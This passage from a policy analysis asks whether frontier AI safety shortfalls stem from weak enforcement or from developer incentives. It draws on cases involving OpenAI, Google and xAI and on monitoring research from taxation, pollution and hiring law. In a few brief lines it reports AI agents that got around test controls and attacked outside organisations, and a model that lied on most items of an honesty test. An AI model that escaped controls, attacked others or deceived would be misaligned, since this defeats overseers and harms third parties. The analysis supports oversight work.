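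The most straightforward reading of the framework favours the critics, but OpenAI's reading has some support. Elsewhere, a table of less developed risk categories lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a model that also has High capabilities. In April 2025, long before the dispute, the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarised the rule much as the critics do, but added the word "probably".

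OpenAI handled its uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently, and this is harder to defend. It assumed the model had High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule that out, but when it had no definitive test for autonomy, it relied on indirect evidence that the model lacked it. The cybersecurity assumption led to safeguards on what customers could do, which outsiders can test, whereas a similar assumption about autonomy would have led to safeguards inside OpenAI that nobody else could check. This fits the enforcement explanation. It would also fit the incentive explanation if the internal safeguards were more expensive, but OpenAI has not published what they would have cost.

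Five months later, a group of OpenAI's agents got around the controls on a test. The attack shows that the danger described in the framework was real. It does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the missing safeguards, because a different model was mainly responsible.

### Google's Deep Think and xAI's honesty threshold

The Midas Project also raised the other two disputes, and Gallagher describes them from its point of view.

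On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro model, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson said Google had carried out additional evaluations, which supported its decision to release the update.

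The following week Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate safety report for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model, and that users had therefore used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. That is plausible, but a higher score alone would not prove it, since a model can also score higher if it uses more computing time on each question.

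If Google ran the additional evaluations, it kept the promise in the passage Gallagher quotes, which mentions doing evaluations but not publishing them. Its shortfall would then be a lack of openness. If it did not run them, it broke the promise. Outsiders can't tell which happened, although an inspector with access to Google's records could probably find out quickly. The case is therefore a good example of the monitoring problem, but it provides little evidence about motive.

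xAI's rule was much clearer. In August 2025 the company published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, which scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with a coding agent, because it takes actions as well as answering questions.

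Anyone could compare the score with the threshold, so poor visibility can't explain this case. Reluctance to delay a release might, since xAI would have had to hold back a finished product a week after publishing the rule. But in August 2025 no law required xAI to follow its framework, so it risked no penalty beyond embarrassment.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit. The company may have worked to make the model more honest because of the threshold, in which case the rule had some effect. It is a thin margin, however. If a test had 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move a score like this by about 1.6 percentage points, so a model that scored 49% might really lie slightly more than half the time.

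OpenAI, Google and xAI all gave essentially the same answer, that the rule did not cover their model. This is some evidence that unclear standards are a cause. But each company interpreted its own rule and resolved the doubt in favour of releasing the model. If honest confusion were the only cause, we would expect companies to sometimes err on the side of caution too. OpenAI may have done so when it classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High without being sure, and other cases may have gone unnoticed because a watchdog has no reason to complain about a company that is too careful.

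### Before and after SB 53

If weak enforcement is the main cause of shortfalls, we might expect developers to have kept their promises better after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

Whether grades in the Index have improved depends on the starting date. Between December 2025 and July 2026, four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. But between July 2025 and July 2026, six of the seven companies graded on both dates improved, and only xAI did worse.

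A fairer test would compare companies that the law covers with companies that it does not. SB 53 probably does not apply to Z.ai and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers, and their scores rose by an average of 0.18 over the year, the same as the average for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. With xAI included, the American average rose by only 0.03. This comparison shows no sign that the law made a difference, but with only seven companies it could easily miss an effect. The Institute also added two indicators after December, one of them on military work, and xAI did not return the survey this time, so changes in method may explain part of the change in scores.

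Individual events since SB 53 took effect are also mixed. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, the Midas Project made its accusations about GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think, and AI agents attacked outside organisations. But OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August while it strengthened its research environments. The pause came a month after the Hugging Face attack and just after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers, so we cannot tell how much SB 53 influenced it.

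The law may also have changed what companies write down. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy because it lists levels of risk but no safeguards that Anthropic must apply at each level. If that is right, Anthropic could abandon promises in its voluntary policy and still comply fully with the law.

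Models also became much better at hacking in the same year, so a test that would have been harmless in 2025 could do damage in 2026. Incident reports under SB 53 could make the state's records look worse even if conduct improved. Because California sued OpenAI under older laws, developers still have to guess how a court would interpret an ambiguous framework.

Even without these complications, one year would be too short to judge a new law. Suppose the industry averages four serious shortfalls a year, and they happen independently. If the law has no effect, there is still a 24% chance of two or fewer the following year, which would make the law look successful. If the law cuts the average to two, there is a 14% chance of four or more, and it would appear to have failed.

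## What happened when monitoring changed in other fields

Researchers have come close to isolating the effect of monitoring on taxpayers and polluting factories. Nobody has run an experiment that changes how closely a regulator watches frontier developers while leaving their competition and costs alone. If weak monitoring is the main cause of violations, better monitoring should reduce them even when breaking the rules stays just as profitable. It should change little if the profit matters more.

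### When somebody else reports the numbers

In Denmark, third parties report most income to the tax authority. Employers report wages, for example, and banks report interest. Only the taxpayer reports other income, such as a self-employed plumber's earnings.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, compared evasion on the two kinds of income. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of over 40,000 people and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected people from both halves.

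Tax audits in Denmark found that people evaded tax on well under 1% of the income that third parties reported, but on roughly 40% of the income they reported themselves. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income.

This comparison alone could be misleading, since people who choose self-employment may be more willing to cheat. The random audits and letters avoid that problem. Both led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties such as employers, since the tax authority already knew about it.

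Kleven and colleagues also studied what happens when cheating pays more. Danish tax rates jump at certain income levels, and a higher rate makes hiding income more profitable. With hypothetical rates, for example, hiding 10,000 kroner would save 4,000 in tax at 40% and 6,000 at 60%. Higher rates increased evasion on self-reported income only slightly.

The Danish results are good evidence for the enforcement explanation, because the chance of detection mattered much more than the gain from evading tax. But detection also changed much more than the gain did. Third-party reporting turns a small chance of detection into near certainty, while a jump in the tax rate raises the gain by perhaps half. In the first section's example, a close race raised the cost of complying from $20 million to $200 million, and the Danish results don't show how people would respond to a tenfold increase.

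SB 53 relies mainly on developers' own reports, like the part of the Danish tax system where people cheated. A cloud provider could report how much computing power a customer had used to train a model, much as an employer reports wages, but the provider would not know whether the customer had tested the model properly.

### Two experiments in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution is severe although the rules are strict. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants through its own inspections. For plants with high pollution potential, it also uses yearly reports from private auditors. Four economists worked with the board on two experiments, one on inspections and one on private audits.

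The experiment in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in field experiments.

The audit experiment, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, left the board's inspections alone. It changed four things for a random half of the plants:

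- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit;
- an independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning the plant;
- in the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well the readings matched the agency's.

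The results were very different. Pollution is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary.

| | More inspections | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in the sample | 960 | 473 |
| Effect on what the board learned | plants more than twice as likely to receive a citation, but the board found no more extreme polluters | auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard |
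| Effect on plants | compliance rose only slightly | average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations |

The inspection experiment suggests that the number of inspectors is a poor measure of enforcement, because results also depend on which plants they inspect. Before the experiment, the board concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Some of these could receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would.

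The penalties explain much of the difference. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) found that regulation was expensive mainly for extreme polluters, and that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost plants about half as much as an ordinary one. Suppose a plant saves $5,000 a year by leaving a filter switched off, and a citation costs it $1,000. Doubling the chance of a citation from 30% to 60% raises the expected penalty from $300 to $600, so the plant still saves money by leaving the filter off.

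Because the penalties stayed small, the weak result counts more against increasing visits as a remedy than against the enforcement explanation as a whole. Duflo and colleagues also found that the board had poor information about pollution, and their simulations suggested that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

### Who pays the auditor

The audit experiment gave the board better information. Before the reform, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the readings properly, so some auditors were probably skipping readings. At plants outside the reform, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The false readings were often just below the limit, so they looked compliant but not suspiciously good.

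Under the old system, an audit firm could lose its licence for inaccurate reports and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But the board believed the reports were useless and barely reviewed them, so an auditor had little to fear from lying and could lose a client by telling the truth.

Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported more truthfully on plants in the reform group, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

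For the plants, the experiment changed almost only the monitoring. The researchers did not make pollution control cheaper or raise fines, yet plants polluted less once the board could expect honest reports. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, as we would expect if they were responding to penalties, because the board reserved its harshest ones for readings far above the limit.

But the reform did change what the auditors gained by being honest. Their false reports had a commercial cause, and the remedy was partly a better way of paying them. Supporters of the incentive explanation can fairly cite this as evidence that money corrupts safety checks, while supporters of the enforcement explanation can answer that the repeat readings also monitored the auditors. The experiment can't settle the argument because it tested all four changes together. Duflo and colleagues had some evidence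 that paying for accuracy helped by itself, but it didn't come from random assignment.

So incentives may fail at one level and enforcement at another. A company may break a rule because its auditor does not report violations, and the auditor may keep quiet because the company is its customer. Calling all of this "weak enforcement" would obscure the auditor's incentive, which the Gujarat reform fixed.

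Choosing auditors independently may not be enough if the company can reward them in other ways. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper on pollution control in China, studies a reform under which outside firms ran cities' air-monitoring stations. The cities did not choose these firms, and the assignments were unrelated to a city's earlier economic or environmental record. But cities could give the same firms other contracts, and measured air pollution fell around the time they signed them. The reform had no effect on such contracts where officials were 58 or older, which suggests that officials awarded them partly in the hope of promotion.

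An AI company could do something similar by hiring its safety auditor as a consultant. Who chooses the auditor matters even if the company pays it nothing. OpenAI chose the two organisations that assessed the Hugging Face attack. Their reports may be entirely sound, but under Gujarat's system the regulator would have chosen the assessors.

### Clean air on the days that count

Even an accurate instrument can give a false picture if people know when it is running. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air-quality monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a fixed schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to examine pollution in those areas on the other five days.

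The schedule creates a natural experiment. Monitoring days rotate through the week, so weekend traffic can't explain a difference, and weather shouldn't follow a six-day cycle. Zou found that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The gap averaged only about 1% to 2% but was larger during periods of high pollution, when a city was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard.

Cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggested to Zou that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. A city that fails the standard can face costly restrictions, so the local officials we might expect to enforce it also have a reason to make the city look compliant. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, the places with the largest gaps are closely associated with mining and wood product manufacturing.

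Some monitors also seem to stop working at convenient times. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A missing reading looks like a technical fault, so a regulator needs data from many monitors to notice a pattern.

These findings show that monitoring affected behavior, since people cut pollution on monitored days without any change in the law or in their business. But they had little reason to keep pollution down when the monitor was off. If a regulator took readings on 61 randomly chosen days a year, about as many as the six-day schedule provides, polluters couldn't plan around them.

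For a frontier developer, the equivalent of a monitored day is the period just before a public release, when outside evaluators may get access to the model. An inspector who examined only models about to be released would not have seen the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### A safety programme without sanctions

In 1989, five years after a chemical disaster killed many people, the American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety promises. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes it as a response to the industry's poor public image. Members agreed to follow codes of good practice, but the early programme had no outside checks and no explicit penalty for ignoring the codes.

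The chemical industry's programme closely resembles voluntary commitments on AI, since in both cases companies in a dangerous industry made public promises together under the threat of regulation. In chemicals, however, researchers could see what happened next, because federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners had joined the programme.

King and Lenox used those reports in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) to compare members with other chemical companies. Members improved no faster than non-members, and seem to have improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, even when a powerful industry body promotes it.

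Lenox offers three reasons why such a programme can fail. Companies with poor records may join because they have the most to gain from a good name (adverse selection). Members can neglect the work because nobody checks it (moral hazard). Since one company's accident damages the whole industry's reputation, each company would like the others to pay for preventing accidents (free riding). Free riding is a small-scale version of the incentive explanation, while moral hazard depends on weak monitoring.

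In this study, unlike in the Gujarat experiments, companies chose whether to join the programme, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that also affected how fast they could improve. The study also compared members with non-members, not a programme with sanctions against one without them. It is therefore better evidence that unenforced promises can fail than that enforcement would have made these promises work.

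Emissions across the industry were falling anyway. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. In response to the study, an industry representative said that a new management system and a mandatory security programme verified by third parties had replaced the old codes.

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later looked back on the research and wrote that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. He added that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. On this account, self-regulation works best when it includes some elements of enforcement.

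Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored much higher on the White House commitments than other signatories, but those scores were based on what companies had published. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the chemical study. If King and Lenox had graded chemical companies on their safety documents, members of Responsible Care might also have scored higher than other companies.

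### New York City's law on hiring software

The closest case in AI is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. The city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

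The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, the rates are 25% and 20%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The law does not set a minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply with the law by publishing that number, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

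Few employers have published the documents the law requires. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit under the law and had found 44 reports by early November 2024.

In the student survey, 18 of the 391 employers (under 5%) had posted an audit, but the compliance rate may have been higher. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The compliance rate would be 9% if 200 of the employers used a covered tool, and 100% if only those 18 did. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth, because an employer that breaks the law looks the same as one that doesn't use a covered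 tool. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and reviewed compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

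Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency did little to look for violations on its own initiative. Relying on complaints works poorly for this law because candidates who never received a notice may not know that software rejected them.

The case favours the enforcement explanation. A bias audit is a small expense for a large employer, and employers are not in a race they could lose through a few weeks' delay. The fines are low, at no more than $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day of use can count as a separate violation, so 100 days at $1,500 a day would cost $150,000. An employer that expected the city to notice would therefore have a good reason to buy an audit.

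Other causes also contributed. Publishing a low impact ratio could help rejected candidates sue, so complying may cost far more than the auditor's fee. The law's scope is also unclear, so even an honest employer could conclude that it does not apply.

New York may yet provide a better test. Timko and Schmidt report that the agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. If many more employers post audits after it does so, while the law and the fines stay the same, better monitoring would be the most likely reason. Lawyers are already warning clients to prepare, and Cunningham and Witt (2026) list the Comptroller's audit among the developments raising the demands on employers who use AI.

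### How far the results carry over to frontier AI

The most obvious difference is the number of companies. The Gujarat audit experiment had 473 plants, enough for differences between individual plants to average out. With six frontier developers, researchers could choose three at random for closer monitoring, but there are only 20 possible groups of three. Even if monitoring had no effect, there would be a one in 20 chance of choosing the three safest companies. Researchers could instead select individual model releases for inspection. But a developer that did not know which releases would be selected might take more care with all of them, which would improve safety but ruin the comparison between inspected and uninspected releases.

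However, a small industry is easier to monitor. The board in Gujarat had to choose which of 20,000 plants to visit, and random visits wasted effort on the cleaner ones. The European Commission sent its safety questions to about ten companies, so it could examine each one closely. The disappointing result of the inspection experiment is therefore less worrying for AI regulation, as long as the penalties are large enough to change companies' behavior.

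The auditors' conflict of interest could be worse in AI. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that lost one client would lose about 7% of its work, while an AI auditor with five clients would lose 20%. Paying auditors from a central fund would address this conflict more directly than asking them to be independent.

The repeat readings are harder to copy in AI because they depended on everyone accepting the same measurement. The agency returned to the same place, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants. No similar instrument exists for measuring the danger of an AI model. A second team could repeat a test of whether a model can break into a server, or check whether a sandbox blocks internet access. But if two teams disagree about whether the overall risk is acceptable, neither has a standard to prove the other wrong.

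Local Law 144 has this problem even though its formula is simple. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and treats these as difficulties for AI auditing in general. Two honest auditors could reach different conclusions about the same tool. Auditors of a frontier model would also have to decide which dangers to test for.

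AI products also change quickly. Local Law 144 allows an audit to be up to a year old, which may be reasonable for software that sorts applications. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro one week after it updated Deep Think. An annual audit would often describe a model that customers no longer used, and a developer could weaken its precautions between audits, much as polluters did on unmonitored days. Checks on a company's procedures would stay current longer than checks on a model, but a company can still carry out a good procedure badly.

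The results on pollution itself are the hardest to apply to AI. Pollution does harm every day, and the damage adds up across plants, so a modest average improvement is valuable. Most of the expected harm from frontier AI may instead come from a few rare disasters, and a regulator that made developers careful 95% of the time could still fail to prevent one.

Rare disasters also make it difficult to learn whether monitoring works. Suppose that each of six developers has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and that better monitoring would halve it. The chance of ten years with no disaster would be 55% without the better monitoring and 74% with it. A regulator that saw no disasters in ten years would therefore learn very little about whether its monitoring had helped.

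Penalties also deter less when the losses are too large for the offender to cover. The Danish tax authority can recover the unpaid tax and add a fine, which most taxpayers can pay, but a developer could not pay for a large enough catastrophe. A regulator would therefore have to penalise missing precautions before anything went wrong. The Gujarat audits suggest that someone other than the developer would first have to choose and pay the auditors who check those precautions.

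## Whether industry influence keeps enforcement weak

Lawmakers decide how large fines are and how many inspectors a regulator can hire, and companies try to influence lawmakers. If that influence is the main reason enforcement is weak, then developer incentives are the more fundamental cause of safety shortfalls, because the desire for profit gives developers a reason both to skip safeguards and to keep enforcement weak.

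The argument is that light rules save developers money, so developers try to shape the rules through lobbying, campaign donations and advice to lawmakers who know less about AI than the developers do. On this view, the resulting rules require little that developers don't already do, or give nobody the power to check compliance. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want, which is now called regulatory capture.

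Suppose a bill would make a developer spend $400 million a year on a safeguard, and $10 million of lobbying would lower the bill's chance of passing from 50% to 45%. Those five percentage points are worth $20 million a year to the developer, so the lobbying pays even though it probably won't affect whether the bill passes. The safeguard might be worth $1 billion a year to the public, but if that is $10 each for 100 million people, none of them has much reason to hire a lobbyist.

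Even if industry influence does keep enforcement weak, enforcement may still be the best place to act. Drug makers are among the biggest lobbyists in Washington, and they still have to run clinical trials. But a new AI inspectorate would probably face steady pressure on its budget and powers, so creating one might not be enough.

### What the companies spend

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. One of the main subjects that year was whether federal law should override state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026).

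Anthropic and OpenAI account for a small but growing part of this lobbying. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the third quarter, they spent $2.11 million and $1.53 million. Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

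*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, put third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) found that the three companies' filings total $5.79 million, and attributed the difference to accounting methods. Either sum is small for this industry, since a developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $7.5 million in under two hours.

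These totals don't show what the companies asked for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that a filing that lists a subject doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed a proposal, or whether the lobbying worked. OpenAI, for instance, listed oversight of AI safety, but it could have argued for either more or less of it.

Campaign spending is larger, and the positions are clearer. Most of the money came from two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* with donor details from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

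| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | light national rules | stricter rules |
| Donors include | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

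The Public First network spends money to elect supporters of regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. But this spending is weak evidence that AI companies themselves pay to elect such candidates. Sledge reports that Amodei gave the network just $1 million, and that Anthropic barred an affiliated nonprofit from using the company's much larger donations on elections.

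Leading the Future's success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Its biggest victory was the defeat of Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Other state legislators may have concluded that writing such a law puts their careers at risk. But the victory also brought a setback, because Brockman abandoned a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, but he later came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

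The industry has also lost in Washington. AI companies failed to persuade Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*. In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying that quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

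Blocking a law is much easier than passing one, though. A bill needs both chambers of Congress, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. The lack of a national law on frontier AI safety is therefore consistent with the influence argument, but a little influence would have been enough to prevent one.

### The provisions that lawmakers dropped

State laws provide better evidence, because anyone can compare early drafts with the final text. CSIS followed several strict provisions through the process.

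| Provision | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Power to shut a model down completely | California's governor vetoed the bill containing it, SB 1047, in 2024, and later bills left it out |
| Compulsory outside evaluation | New York and California both dropped it, but Illinois kept it |
| Ban on releasing a model whose risks are too high | New York dropped it |
| Protection for whistleblowers | New York dropped it, but California kept it |

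Outside evaluators and whistleblowers help a regulator find violations, so dropping them lowers p, the chance of detection in the first section's condition. Evaluators' fees are small for a company with billions in revenue. Companies that opposed compulsory evaluation may therefore have worried more about what an evaluator would find than about the fees, although they could also have feared leaks or incompetent evaluators.

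CSIS says that New York's evaluation requirement faced "fierce opposition", and thinks industry opposition probably helped defeat the bans on risky releases. But it describes the process as "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and campaigners helped shape rules in several places while company practice also changed. A lawmaker who doesn't know which safeguards are workable might copy what companies already do because it has been tried, so a law could end up weak without any pressure from companies.

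Not all of the industry welcomed the weaker laws, either. An analysis of SB 53 by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, among the bill's opponents. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after a round of amendments. We can't tell from the timing whether Anthropic would have endorsed a stricter version.

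### Anthropic's two frameworks

A company can also weaken a law after it passes, without lobbying. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, so the developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less in it.

Gallagher believes Anthropic did this with its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), which she considers much thinner than the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. She adds that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant, "because the FCF was designed to be easy to pass".

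Anthropic says its compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and grew out of practices the company had followed for years. Its voluntary policy sets out what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that goes further than the law. Keeping the two separate is a reasonable way to encourage ambitious promises, because if every aspiration became a legal duty, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to publish fewer of them.

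In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as competition intensified. Two months later, it openly dropped its promise to pause. This was consistent with the announcement, because the promise was not a transparency practice and Anthropic did not drop it quietly. But SB 53 did not protect that promise, which was the most expensive one to keep.

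Larger fines could make this problem worse. They would give a developer more reason to keep the promises in its binding framework, but also more reason to leave promises out of the next version. A minimum standard that developers can't edit would prevent this, but companies would then have a reason to lobby over it.

### Why companies ask for regulation

Some AI developers have asked for strong rules, which suggests that developers don't always gain from weak ones. OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models in 2023, and in September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have also backed SB 813 and AB 1405, two California bills on independent checks of AI systems.

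The incentive explanation can account for some of this. In the two-team race described earlier, each team would support a rule that bound both, even though neither would be careful alone. A company in this position has a selfish reason to want strong enforcement, because a rule that its rival can ignore leaves it worse off than no rule.

A company may also support a rule because it already complies. Suppose a rule requires a safeguard that costs $50 million a year. A developer that already has the safeguard gains an advantage over rivals that must start paying for it, even if the safeguard is useless. Anthropic's proposal for national transparency rules partly fits this pattern, since its "flexible, lightweight requirements" are based on what responsible developers already do (Anthropic). But the proposal would exempt smaller companies, so it would be a poor way to keep start-ups out of the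 market.

National rules can also replace stricter state ones. The dispute between Leading the Future and its opponents is largely over whether Congress should override state laws, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. In a policy document, Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only if it enacts a rigorous national system, and only for the functions that system covers. A company's call for national regulation is therefore hard to judge until the company says which state laws would stay in force.

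OpenAI called for new rules in September, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when such rules looked more likely anyway. The company may have been sincere, or it may have wanted to influence the rules and repair its reputation. A company's support is more convincing if it backs a rule it does not yet meet and keeps backing it as lawmakers settle the details. Support for outside checks is also more convincing than support for disclosure, if the checks are compulsory and the company can't choose a friendly checker.

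On 29 September OpenAI and five other companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. At least in public, OpenAI had asked for more regulation than the White House gave it.

### Causes outside the industry

Governments have their own reasons to favor light rules, including rivalry with other countries. CSIS describes winning the race against China as the focus of the Trump administration's policy. During negotiations on the EU's AI Act, some national governments were reluctant to impose duties on frontier developers. A government that wants its country to lead might enforce rules weakly even if no company asked it to.

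The White House has repeatedly tried to limit state regulation. After Congress dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, Trump signed an executive order that December creating a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also outlined possible limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws but proposed no national requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification, according to Gallagher. A draft bill by two members of Congress in June was closer to a compromise, since it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years but create national duties similar to those in the state laws (CSIS).

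It is hard to tell how much industry influence shaped these policies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans. The donations might have changed the administration's views, or the donors might have supported politicians who already agreed with them.

Small budgets are a cause of weak enforcement that depends less on industry influence. New York City enforced its hiring-software law badly, and Gujarat's pollution board barely read its auditors' reports. Frontier developers had nothing to do with either case. Weak enforcement is common even without AI lobbying, so the lobbying can't be a necessary cause.

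The industry contributes to the shortage of experts through hiring rather than politics. If a regulator can pay a specialist $200,000 and a developer offers $1 million, the specialist will probably join the developer. The regulator then has fewer people who can evaluate a model, even if the developer only wanted to build a better one. More money for regulators' salaries would help, but limits on lobbying would not.

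### Evidence about which cause comes first

The same few developers operate in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, so they gain about as much from cutting safety in one place as in another, but their political influence differs. If that influence is the main cause of weak enforcement, rules should be weakest where developers employ the most people and give the most to politicians.

The pattern so far loosely fits this prediction. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, dropped compulsory outside evaluation, while Illinois kept it. The EU, where most frontier developers are foreign, gave its regulator the strongest powers. But New York also dropped compulsory evaluation, though none of those four companies has its headquarters there. Illinois acted later than California, after Mythos had made officials more worried about AI, and Europe regulates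 many industries more strictly than America does. With so few places to compare, any of these differences could explain the result.

Researchers could test for influence more directly by comparing draft bills with companies' lobbying letters. Suppose companies asked lawmakers to delete 20 provisions and lawmakers deleted 15, but deleted only five of 20 similar provisions that no company had mentioned. That would be good evidence of influence, especially if the final wording matched the companies' letters. Researchers would have to choose the comparison provisions carefully, because companies are more likely to attack badly written provisions that would have failed anyway.

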